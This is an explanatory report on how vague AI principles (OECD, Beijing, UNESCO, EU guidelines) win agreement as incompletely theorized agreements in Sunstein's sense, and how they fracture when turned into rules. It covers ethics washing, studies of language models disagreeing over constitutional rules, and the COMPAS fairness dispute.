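# Vague AI principles: how they win agreement and what happens when they become rules

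## What an incompletely theorized agreement is

Governments, AI companies and researchers broadly agree that artificial intelligence should be fair, transparent and under human control, but they agree much less about what a developer has to do to comply. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such accords incompletely theorized agreements. The parties leave part of the reasoning open. They may accept a principle without settling what it requires in particular cases, or accept a result without settling why it is right. Sunstein developed the idea in the 1990s to explain how people who disagree about basic values can still make law, and the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas later applied it to AI.

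In 1964, for example, the US Congress prohibited employers from discriminating on the basis of race. Fifteen years later the Supreme Court had to decide what that meant. Kaiser Aluminum and the steelworkers' union had agreed to reserve half the places in a craft training program for black workers. At the company's plant in Gramercy, Louisiana, 5 of the 273 skilled craft workers were black, in an area where black people made up about 39 percent of the workforce. Brian Weber, a white worker who failed to get a place, sued. He should have won if "discriminate" covers any distinction by race, but the program was legal if the word covers only distinctions that rest on prejudice or hostility. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) notes that a good dictionary leaves both readings open. A legislator with either reading in mind could therefore have voted for the 1964 text in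 good conscience. The Court upheld the program by five votes to two.

### Three ways to leave the reasoning open

A complete theory of a subject, in Sunstein's sense, consists of a general theory, a concrete conclusion, and the steps connecting them. Hardly anyone has all of these for any subject, and people with different values are even less likely to agree on all of them. Sunstein distinguishes three kinds of partial agreement by which parts people share.

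Sometimes people agree on a general principle but on nothing more specific. For example, they may agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, or favor racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. Sunstein calls this an incompletely specified agreement; this report uses the term "agreement on a principle".

Sometimes people agree on a mid-level principle but not on the reasons behind it or how it applies to particular cases. For example, many people accept that government may not restrict speech unless it can show a clear and present danger. Some justify this rule by the consequences of censorship, others by individual rights. They also disagree, possibly along different lines, about whether the rule protects a particular speech by a member of the Ku Klux Klan.

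Sometimes people agree on particulars, meaning a concrete rule or result and perhaps a modest reason for it, without sharing a more general theory. For example, three people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species because one believes that humans have obligations to nature, another worries about the stability of ecosystems, and a third hopes that some obscure plant will yield a medicine. Likewise, two people can agree that the speed limit is 60 miles per hour and that a driver named Jones broke it, even if neither has much of a theory of criminal punishment.

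Sunstein focuses on agreement about particulars and reserves nearly all praise for it. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995), the *Harvard Law Review* article that followed the lectures, makes this focus the distinctive feature of the account. Most AI principles are instead agreements on a principle. Like the statement that the races should be equal, the statement that AI should be fair leaves people to work out what it requires in particular cases. Anyone who cites Sunstein to defend AI principles therefore needs to check which of the arguments apply to them.

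Someone eventually has to settle what the agreement left open, and Sunstein argues that this usually falls to people who were not party to it. For example, legislators who could not agree on how strict a regulation should be could often agree that it should be "feasible" or "reasonable," or that it should provide "a margin of safety." They then created a regulatory agency and left it to work out what those terms meant.

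American workplace law shows how much can depend on a vague word. In 1970 Congress told the Labor Department to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible." It did not specify whether that meant as far as industry could technically and financially manage, or only as far as the benefits justified the cost. The difference could be very expensive for an employer with a dusty factory. In 1980 Justice William Rehnquist complained that the feasibility requirement was a "legislative mirage" that took whatever form the viewer wanted. The Supreme Court settled the question in 1981, in a case about cotton dust, when it held that "feasible" did not call for weighing costs against benefits.

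Handing over the decision can be sensible. Much of Sunstein's second lecture compares rules, which fix most outcomes in advance ("do not go over 60 miles per hour"), with standards, which leave them for later ("do not drive unreasonably fast"). Lawmakers do better to avoid rules when they lack the information to write good ones, are too divided to agree on any, or face circumstances changing so fast that a rule would soon be obsolete. These conditions describe AI rather well. But Sunstein adds that lawmakers should also have no special reason to fear bias or corruption in the people who will apply the standard, and should not disagree with them much. Without that trust, lawmakers will want a rule, even a crude one. A government that signs an open-ended AI principle is therefore taking a risk on the people who will later decide what it requires.

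### Moving down to particulars

When an abstraction divides people, Sunstein recommends that they move to something more specific and see whether they can agree on that. He calls this conceptual descent. By contrast, a philosopher faced with disagreement about a case would instinctively look for a more abstract theory to settle it.

The best worked example in the lectures is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved. But the commissioners had different rankings, and if each insisted that the crime at hand was worse than the last one, sentences would only climb. Stephen Breyer, a commissioner and later a Supreme Court justice, suggested that anyone who doubted that people would disagree rank all the crimes this way, ask friends to do the same,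 and compare the lists. Others urged the commission to base sentences on deterrence. That also failed, because nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to the amount of crime prevented, and Sunstein doubts that all seven members would have accepted deterrence as the whole purpose of punishment.

So the commission gave up on theory and took the typical sentence that judges had imposed in the past as its baseline, giving specific, limited reasons wherever it departed from that. The commissioners could accept the resulting numbers without agreeing on what punishment is for. Sunstein acknowledges that past practice may have included ignorance, confusion and prejudice, which a baseline built from it would carry forward.

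The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, is a famous international example of an incompletely theorized agreement. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who contributed to a UNESCO inquiry into the basis of human rights, told a story about a meeting where someone was amazed that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The reply was that they did agree, on condition that nobody asked them why. The drafters followed the same policy. Delegates proposed language that traced human dignity to God or to nature, but the final text includes neither.

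The rights on the list are fairly abstract, though people often tell this story as a triumph of the specific over the abstract. Article 17 gives everyone the right to own property "alone as well as in association with others," which fits both private ownership and collective farms. The governments left open both the reasons for the right and much of its content, which puts the Declaration closest to Sunstein's middle category. Even so, the Soviet Union and seven other states abstained.

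The philosopher John Rawls had a related idea, the overlapping consensus. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online reference for law students, illustrates it with Catholics and secular humanists who affirm the same or a similar conception of justice, the Catholics for reasons in the natural law tradition and the humanists for reasons of their own. Sunstein accepts the resemblance but says the two ideas are far from the same. Rawls was more interested in people who can agree on abstract principles despite disagreeing about particular cases, while Sunstein was more interested in people who can agree on the cases despite disagreeing about the principles, including people who have no theory and are not looking for one.

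On that comparison, AI principles look more like Rawls's subject than Sunstein's. But an overlapping consensus, as Rawls defined it, also requires each party to support the principles on moral grounds and to keep supporting them if the balance of power shifts. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only as long as it suits both sides. A government that signs an AI declaration mainly because refusing would look bad has entered a *modus vivendi*.

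Sunstein gives seven reasons to favor agreement on particulars. A couple are mostly about judges, who are short of time and have to treat earlier decisions as fixed. Others apply more widely. People with deep disagreements can act together without attacking each other's convictions. Grand theories of free speech or property tend to be too crude for the range of values at stake, and attention to actual cases helps correct this. Losers "lose a decision, but not the world," because nobody has declared their whole outlook inadmissible. Moral views can also develop over time, since no finished theory prevents it.

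An agreement on a principle has some of these advantages, since it also lets people keep their convictions and reconsider later. But it doesn't decide what to do in a particular case. The Sentencing Commission's members agreed on numbers that a judge could use immediately. A statement that sentences should be just would not have given judges that kind of guidance.

Sunstein (2007) views abstractions more favorably in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, which distinguishes two kinds of agreement instead of three. Agreements on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech or equality under the law, are crucial to making a constitution, while agreements on particular doctrines and practices are crucial to living under one. The best support in Sunstein's work for vague AI principles is this idea that a founding document can be abstract because it begins a process. The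 comparison is limited because a constitution usually comes with courts that have the authority to decide what "equality" requires and whose rulings bind even people who dislike them, and an international declaration on AI usually has no equivalent.

### Vague, ambiguous and contested words

"Vague" is a convenient label for all of this, and it covers several problems with different remedies.

A word is vague in the strict sense when it has clear cases and borderline cases with no sharp line between them. In the early 1970s, Jacksonville, Florida, made it a crime to be a vagrant, a category that included "habitual loafers" and people "wandering or strolling around" with no lawful purpose. The police decided how much loafing was habitual, and the people they arrested included two white women traveling in a car with two black men. The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down in 1972, partly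 because it gave the police unfettered discretion. Drafters can often fix this type of vagueness by setting a cutoff, such as a speed limit, that is a little arbitrary but that most people can accept.

An ambiguous word, unlike a vague one, has two or more distinct meanings, and a drafter has to pick one. "Discriminate" in the 1964 statute could mean making any distinction by race or only a hostile one, so drawing a line along a scale would not have helped Brian Weber or Kaiser Aluminum. Picking a meaning is also politically difficult, because some people who supported the word will find that they had the other meaning in mind.

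In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie coined the phrase "essentially contested concepts" for words like "democracy" and "art." Everyone uses such a word as praise and can point to some of the same admired examples. But the thing they admire has many ingredients, which people weigh differently, and each side knows that others dispute its way of using the word. Gallie thought that these disputes were genuine, with real arguments on each side, and that no argument would end them. A statute can stipulate a definition of "fair," but those who lose out will still call the stipulated thing unfair, and that will be a legitimate use of the word.

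"Fair", "transparent" and "under human control" each have all these problems to different degrees. "Fair" is the most plainly contested. "Transparent" is often just ambiguous, since it can mean publishing a model's code, explaining a decision to the person affected, or reporting to a regulator. "Under human control" is vague across the wide range of cases between a person who makes every decision and a person who could in theory shut the system down.

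Ambiguity is strategic when drafters see that a phrase is open and leave it open on purpose, so that parties who disagree can all sign. Sunstein thinks the 1964 Congress had not thought about programs meant to remedy past discrimination, which would make the ambiguity accidental. Rehnquist, dissenting in Weber's case, read the congressional debates as showing that legislators had considered racial preferences and ruled them out. The ambiguity would have been strategic if the bill's sponsors had foreseen the question and kept quiet to hold their majority together. The statute's wording would be identical under all three accounts, so telling them apart requires the drafting history, which is often private for international declarations.

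### Concessions and objections

Sunstein argues for a presumption in favor of incompletely theorized agreements, and spends much of the first lecture on its limits. People can agree on something bad. A stable system can be unjust, in which case it should probably become less stable. Courts need a fair amount of theory to decide some cases at all, and to decide others well. If judges have a good theory and can agree on it, they should use it.

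The lectures also take up three objections. One, which goes back to the English philosopher and law reformer Jeremy Bentham, is that people who reason from existing decisions will be too respectful of existing practice. Sunstein replies that it depends on which decisions they start from. After *Brown v. Board of Education* ended segregation in schools, courts reasoned by analogy to strike down segregation elsewhere, which was a bold change to existing practice.

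Another objection is that reasoning from cases works only among people who already agree on a good deal. Sunstein partly accepts this. Judges share common ground because they must respect precedents, even ones they think are wrong. Politics and morality may have no such precedents, so reasoning from cases can be less conclusive there. This matters a lot for AI, because diplomats negotiating over it have few binding precedents to argue from, and conceptual descent may leave them disagreeing about smaller things.

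The third objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that judges should seek the interpretation that makes the best sense of the law as a whole. He imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, with unlimited time to work out the full theory. In Dworkin's view, real judges do the same kind of work with less time. To say that one case is like another, a judge has to rely on some principle, and that principle might be wrong. The only way to find out is to test it against other cases and against political morality, which leads to more general theory. Without such testing, the law may end up divided into areas that each make sense but contradict one another. Sunstein concedes some truth in this but denies that ordinary judges are doing what Hercules does with less time. They work with people who disagree with them, and a judge who insisted on deciding everything from first principles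 would seem odd to colleagues.

Dworkin returned to the argument in a 1997 lecture, *In Praise of Theory*. He said that judges do not have to begin with theory, but that any case may force them to turn to it, and they cannot know in advance which cases will. For judges, the two sides of the dispute are probably about equally strong, because precedent settles so much. Dworkin's position seems stronger for AI principles, because an official who has to turn "fair" into a test, with no earlier rulings to copy, will not get far without some view of what makes a decision unfair.

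### How shared principles fracture

Operationalizing a principle means turning it into something people can check, such as a measure, a test, a duty or a threshold. Supporters then discover what they have agreed to. When some of them dislike the result, the agreement breaks down in four main ways: rival definitions, compliance on paper, delay and exit.

In a dispute over rival definitions, all sides use the same word but give it different meanings. In Weber's case, for example, the two sides read "discriminate" differently, and both could sincerely claim to be defending the 1964 statute.

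Compliance on paper means accepting the official definition and satisfying its letter while avoiding its purpose. Sunstein observes that rules are prone to this because their limits are clear, so someone can stay just outside them and do the same harm. This fracture is also the hardest to spot, since a company that has changed its conduct may have much the same paperwork as one that has not.

Delay keeps a duty in law but prevents it from taking effect. The Clean Air Act imposed severe requirements on pollutants once the Environmental Protection Agency had listed them. Sunstein recounts that the agency's officials responded by no longer listing pollutants, which avoided the requirements without anyone having to repeal the law or argue against clean air.

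When a vague agreement is made specific, the most visible consequence is that some parties may leave. In 1992 governments agreed in a United Nations convention to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, without committing to numerical limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set such limits for the richer countries. Canada ratified it, far exceeded its limit, and announced in December 2011 that it was withdrawing, though it remained a party to the 1992 convention.

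## How governments and companies came to agree on AI principles, 2016 to 2021

Between 2016 and 2021, governments, companies and expert groups published dozens of statements of AI principles. Like the 1992 climate convention, most named goals without setting measurable limits. This made them easy to accept, even for parties that agreed on little else.

### The texts and who accepted them

In April 2016 Japan proposed principles for AI research to the other G7 countries at a meeting of technology ministers in Takamatsu. The first widely known list came from researchers. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar, California, and asked attendees about draft principles. The institute kept only the 23 that at least 90 percent of them supported. With a threshold that high, a small minority can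 remove any statement specific enough for it to object to. One surviving principle is that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI because there is "no consensus" about them. None of the 23 deals with bias or discrimination, which became a standard item in later lists.

The most influential list came from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, in May 2019. An expert group of more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions and universities did the preparatory work. All 36 members accepted the principles, as did six other countries, including Argentina and Brazil. A month later, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD text, adding the support of China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia.

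The G20 version kept the OECD's principle that those who build or run AI systems should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values." Neither the G20 nor the OECD defined democratic values. The Chinese government lists democracy among its "core socialist values," so its delegates could accept the phrase without conceding anything about elections. The G20 countries supported the principles but called them non-binding, and they only took note of the OECD's accompanying recommendations to governments.

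Three days after the OECD vote, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, published the Beijing AI Principles. Peking University, Tsinghua University and an industry alliance that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent joined it. A group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission had issued its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, with seven requirements that EU legislators later referred to in the preamble to the AI Act of 2024. The text with the most signatories is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. The United States, which had left UNESCO in 2018, was not among them.

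### The phrases that let parties sign

| | Fairness | Transparency | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (2019) | Respect for "non-discrimination and equality, diversity, fairness, social justice" | "Meaningful information, appropriate to the context, and consistent with the state of art" | Safeguards "such as capacity for human determination" |
| Beijing (2019) | "Making the system as fair as possible" | "Improving its transparency, explainability, and predictability" | Continuous efforts to improve "controllability" |
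| UNESCO (2021) | "All reasonable efforts" to minimize discriminatory or biased outcomes | A level "appropriate to the context and impact" | "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems" |

Much of the agreement depends on qualifiers. Under the OECD's transparency principle, a patients' group can argue that medicine is a context that demands a full explanation of every diagnosis, and a company can reply that the state of the art does not allow one. "As fair as possible" and "all reasonable efforts" leave similar room for disagreement. These phrases resemble "to the extent feasible" in the American workplace law of 1970, except that no court is responsible for deciding what the OECD's wording means.

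The texts differ most on human control. The OECD offers human determination only as an example of a safeguard. The Beijing principles list controllability alongside robustness and reliability, as a property of the system that an engineer could improve without giving anyone a say in decisions. UNESCO's sentence about life and death comes close to a prohibition, though "as a rule" leaves room for exceptions. The EU guidelines describe three arrangements, in which a person can intervene in every decision, monitor the system and step in when necessary, or decide when and how to use the system. They add that intervening in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and let the choice of arrangement depend on the application and its risks.

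The OECD countries made their principles more specific when they revised them in May 2024. They called for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. They also said that people affected by a system should be able to learn about the sources of its data, among other things, but only "where feasible and useful."

There is some evidence that the group that drafted the EU guidelines left gaps on purpose. One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, published an account soon after the guidelines came out. He had worked on a list of "red lines," uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens. He wrote that other members objected to the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable," and the final guidelines speak of "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called the result "lukewarm" and "deliberately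 vague" (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026, *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*). This is the testimony of one unhappy member, but it suggests that the group used strategic ambiguity, choosing a softer text when it had a firmer one available.

UNESCO's members also agreed to a fairly specific principle, that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China accepted it even though it surveils its population extensively. UNESCO recommendations are not binding, so governments can easily agree to even specific principles without changing what they do.

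### Counting the agreement

By 2019 there were enough lists for researchers to study them in bulk. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), three ethicists at ETH Zurich, collected 84 documents, nearly 90 percent of which had appeared after 2016. Companies had issued 19 of them and government agencies 18. The researchers coded the contents by hand and sorted them into eleven principles, none of which appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Each of these five appeared in more than half of the documents, and people usually cite the study for this convergence. The other six were beneficence (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

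The method probably makes the agreement look broader than it was. Jobin and colleagues counted a document under justice and fairness if it mentioned any of more than a dozen ideas, including equality, diversity, accessibility, redress and the distribution of benefits. A company's promise to reduce bias in its data and a union's call to share the gains from automation would both have counted. The sample was also lopsided, since the United States and the United Kingdom together produced more than a third of the documents and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

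Jobin and colleagues were more interested in the differences. The documents differed on what each principle means, why it matters, whom and what it applies to, and how to implement it. Transparency, for instance, could mean disclosing source code, how data is used, a system's limitations, or who had invested in it. Some issuers wanted transparency to reduce harm, others to meet legal duties or win customers' trust, and a few connected it with democracy. Much of this agreement therefore belongs in Sunstein's middle category, where people share a mid-level principle but agree on little about the reasons for it or how to apply it.

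The principles also differed according to the interests of the organizations that issued them. Data protection offices and nonprofits were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Companies wrote about fairness and unwanted bias much more often than about discrimination, which is illegal in many countries. Public bodies were more concerned with jobs. Some proposals also conflicted. For example, developers may need larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, which is hard to combine with giving individuals more control over their data.

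*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a second count by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, identified eight themes in 36 prominent documents. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36, privacy and accountability in 97 percent, transparency and explainability in 94 percent, and human control of technology in 69 percent. The higher figures may partly reflect the choice of prominent documents, whose drafters tended to read each other's work. Fairness and transparency were close to universal in both studies. Human control was less common, and Jobin and colleagues had no separate category for it. The nearest, freedom and autonomy, appeared in 40 percent of their documents.

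### Why principles worked in medicine

Many of the lists resemble the four principles of medical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979, which are respect for autonomy, beneficence, avoiding harm, and justice. The medical principles are no more precise than the OECD's, yet hospitals use them. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that they work in medicine because of supporting conditions, four of which AI development lacked.

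Doctors and patients share the aim of making the patient better, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers mostly work for companies, whose interests can conflict with those of users or of people assessed using the system. Medicine also has a long professional history, with codes and a shared idea of what a good doctor does, whereas AI developers come from many backgrounds and have nothing similar. Hospitals have tested methods for turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees, review boards and a large stock of past cases. Doctors who behave badly can also be held accountable through a malpractice suit or the loss of their license. Developers need no license, though Mittelstadt suggested that those who build high-risk systems perhaps should. Without these conditions, Mittelstadt thought, agreement on principles could hide deep political disagreement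 about what they require.

In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, the philosopher Emanuele Ratti (2025) disputes part of this. Ratti accepts that AI development is not much like medicine as a profession, but denies that the principles depend on the likeness. Beauchamp and Childress derived them from what they called common morality, which applies to all human conduct, including building AI. This is a decent answer to anyone who doubts that the principles apply to AI developers, but it doesn't resolve Mittelstadt's practical question, since a developer can accept common morality and still have no committee to consult and no license to lose.

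Other defenders compare AI principles to constitutions, as Sunstein's later work would suggest. On this view, Mittelstadt asked too much of documents only a few years old. How well the comparison holds depends on who adopted the principles. The European Union has a parliament that could write the experts' requirements into law and courts that can interpret that law, while the G20 has neither. Elizabeth Seger defends principles more modestly in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). She concedes that they are a poor starting point for writing rules, but argues that they are valuable mainly because they influence the culture of AI development. That may be true, but it's difficult to test.

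### Ethics washing

Some critics go further and say many companies never intended to work out the details. "Ethics washing" means publishing ethical commitments to improve a reputation or hold off regulation, without changing conduct. Metzinger applied the term to the EU guidelines, but academics have mostly applied it to companies.

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, looked for signs of it in what OpenAI published between 2015 and mid-2025. Of 424 articles on the company's website, 16 contained any form of the word "ethics," and 11 of those used it only once. In 2024 the articles mentioned safety 687 times and ethics 7 times. The researchers interpret this as a narrowing of the subject, away from vocabulary that academics and campaigners use. But word counts are weak evidence about conduct, because a company can do serious work on bias under the heading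 of safety, or mention ethics often without acting on it.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. The company then published AI principles, including a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In 2019 it appointed an outside ethics council and dissolved it about a week later, after staff objected to one of the members. In February 2025 it dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance. A critic can fairly conclude that the principles bound Google only as long as they suited it. But people noticed the change immediately because the pledge was specific. It would be hard to tell whether a company had abandoned a vaguer promise, such as Google's 2018 principle to "be socially beneficial."

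The legal scholar Elettra Bietti answered the charge in 2020 by warning against "ethics bashing," in which critics who are rightly suspicious of corporate ethics dismiss moral argument altogether. Without it, they can't say what is wrong with a company's conduct. Another answer is that the principles led to practical work. Papademas and colleagues examined the OECD's catalogue of tools for applying its principles, which listed 938 in July 2025. Transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Few tools helped explain individual decisions or dealt with environmental effects, perhaps because these are harder to package. The catalogue shows that people built things in response to the principles, or at least described what they built in those terms, but it doesn't show how many developers use them.

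### A proposal to agree on policies instead

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas used Sunstein's idea to address a quarrel among people who wanted AI regulated. One group worked on harms that were already visible, such as biased algorithms and surveillance. The other worried more about what much more capable future systems might do. Stix and Maas thought both groups would have more influence if they made joint proposals to policymakers, and that they could do this without settling which problem was more important.

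They pointed to nanotechnology, where a public dispute between two leading researchers in 2003 made the field look hopelessly divided. By contrast, scientists who opposed missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete policy goals, built relationships with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

Stix and Maas suggested four areas where the two groups could cooperate. Both could support norms for publishing AI research that others might misuse, because one group feared crime and disinformation now and the other feared the open release of dangerous systems later. Both could also back international limits on military AI and defend public debate against AI-generated disinformation. Finally, they could oppose opaque systems that steer people's behavior, which one group saw as a threat to privacy and the other as a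 way for a future regime to make its values permanent.

These are meant to be agreements on particulars, like the endangered species law in Sunstein's example, but the ones Stix and Maas describe are still broad areas of policy. An agreement to "limit military AI" leaves almost everything undecided. The groups would have to agree on something like a certification scheme with named tests before Sunstein's arguments fully applied.

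Stix and Maas admit that their proposal has limits. An agreement that skips the underlying dispute can break without warning when a new question exposes that dispute. Such an agreement is a stopgap, and settling early on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy. The proposal also assumes that AI policy is urgent, which some people deny. Their most serious worry is that a careless agreement will settle on vague principles, which would discourage people from discussing their differences without producing any policy. Most of the texts from 2016 to 2021 fit that description, so the best-known application of Sunstein's theory to AI is also an argument against relying on AI principles.

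### Measuring disagreement under shared words

Social scientists have long known that people agree more about principles than about cases. In 1960 the political scientists James Prothro and Charles Grigg reported that more than nine in ten voters in Ann Arbor and Tallahassee endorsed basic principles of democracy, such as a minority's freedom to criticize the majority. The same voters divided sharply over specific cases, such as whether a communist should be allowed to give a speech in their city. Some of the agreement on principles may not have meant much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises this problem for AI principles, citing older survey research in which people endorsed abstractions they had never seriously considered.

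*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how people in different countries rank the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues had identified. The 829 participants, from the United States, China, Germany and Australia, each made eleven choices between two imaginary AI systems for medicine, lending or education. Each system had four of the principles as features. The weights estimated from these choices, with solidarity set at zero, were highest overall for privacy (0.23), fairness (0.18) and transparency (0.16). But privacy had a weight of 0.37 in Australia and 0.08 in China, where fairness and transparency mattered most. The largest group of participants, 47 percent, showed no clear preference for any principle except responsibility.

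So people who accept the same list of principles can still disagree about which should take priority when they conflict. The experiment probably understates this disagreement, because participants learned only that a system was "designed to be fair in operation" and never had to decide whether a particular loan refusal was fair.

Researchers can test that kind of disagreement on a large scale with language models, which AI companies train partly on written principles. Anthropic calls its principles a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a model specification. Researchers can give several models the same principle and case and see whether they reach the same verdict. Models are imperfect substitutes for governments because they have no economic or political interests to protect, but this makes disagreement between them more striking, since such interests can't explain it.

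*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and asked five other models to judge whether answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases. That share was above 85 percent for the rule requiring recognition of equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination. A rule about preferring human control was also among the five that divided the models most.

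In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where principles conflict by generating more than 300,000 requests that set one reasonable value against another. They gave the requests to twelve models from four companies and scored how strongly each answer favored either value. In more than 70,000 cases, the answers diverged substantially across most of the models. This figure is weak evidence of how often models diverge in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to cause conflict. Some of the divergence may also be deliberate, since the companies want their models to behave differently.

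Zhang and colleagues avoided the second problem with a narrower test. They had three models from different companies judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the published specification that the five share. The judges faulted all five answers to 1.1 percent of requests in a random sample, and to 5.1 percent of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with each other. For some of these requests, no answer could have complied, because the specification required models both to assume good intentions and to avoid helping with harm.

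The judges often disagreed too. Any two gave the same verdict 68 to 77 percent of the time, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. Applying the same requirement to be factual, one judge approved because the curriculum contained nothing false, while another found a violation because leaving out well-established theories was itself inaccurate.

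Human judgments also stray from written principles. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) used two large collections of paired chatbot answers in which people had marked the better answer in each pair. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide which answer each of 21 principles favored. Even when all the principles that favored an answer favored the same one, people had picked the other in 28.9 percent of cases in one collection and 14.4 percent in the other. These people had not been working from the 21 principles, and some of the disagreement may come from how GPT-4o interpreted them.

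Clearer drafting sometimes helps. He and his colleagues rewrote five of the most divisive rules and tested them on a single model, which they told to read the rules as twelve different kinds of lawyer would. Disagreement fell sharply, but the rewriting changed a duty to "respect" everyone's privacy and property into a duty not to "infringe upon" them. Most of the people who checked the new wording saw no substantial change in meaning, though a government that wanted privacy actively protected might well object.

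The benefit may also be smaller when the readers really are different. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports that pairs of models agreed 72 percent of the time on which answer a principle favored, while a single model repeating the task agreed with itself 81 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement between models was therefore noise, but not all of it. Less ambiguous principles raised agreement between models only to 73 percent. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends adding human decisions on actual cases, drawn from a range of cultures, to show what the principles mean. This is close to Sunstein's advice to move down to particulars, and it would require people from those cultures to agree on the decisions.

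## Fairness: rival formulas, bias audits and discrimination law, 2016 to 2026

Almost every list of AI principles includes fairness, but without specifying what a developer should measure. In 2016 a dispute over a tool used in American criminal courts showed that two groups of analysts could each choose a different measure of fairness, calculate it correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

### The dispute over COMPAS

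The tool, called COMPAS, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. A company named Northpointe developed it. In Broward County, Florida, courts mainly used the scores to decide whether to release people before trial. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and checked which defendants the police arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Its published counts give these results:

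| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored 5 or more | 59% | 35% |
| Scored 5 or more, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Scored 4 or less, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those who scored 5 or more | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled black defendants higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did, it had more often labeled white defendants low risk. Northpointe replied that the scores were equally predictive for both races, because similar shares of black and white defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended.

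ProPublica and Northpointe were each right about their own measure. ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged by COMPAS, while Northpointe measured how many of the people COMPAS flagged went on to reoffend. A judge deciding what to do with a score will probably care more about Northpointe's measure. ProPublica answered that the results looked very different to a defendant whom the tool had wrongly marked as a future criminal.

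*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a processing error in ProPublica's data that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error also affected the predictive values but had little effect on the error rates that ProPublica's case depended on. A deeper problem is that the data record arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can predict arrest equally well for both races and still exaggerate how often black defendants commit crimes.

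### Why the measures conflict

Three measures of fairness come up repeatedly in these arguments. Equal selection rates means that a tool picks the same share of each group, whether for a job interview or for detention. Equal error rates means, for example, that a tool predicting reoffending wrongly flags the same share of people in each group who will not reoffend, and misses the same share of those who will. Equal predictive value means that a flag is equally likely to be correct in each group.

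The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's were bound to conflict in Broward County. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into two categories:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that will reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

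The identity follows from the definitions of its terms. Multiplying the base rate p by (1−FNR) gives the correct flags as a share of the group. Multiplying that by (1−PPV)/PPV gives the wrong flags as a share of the group. Dividing the result by (1−p), the share of the group that will not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

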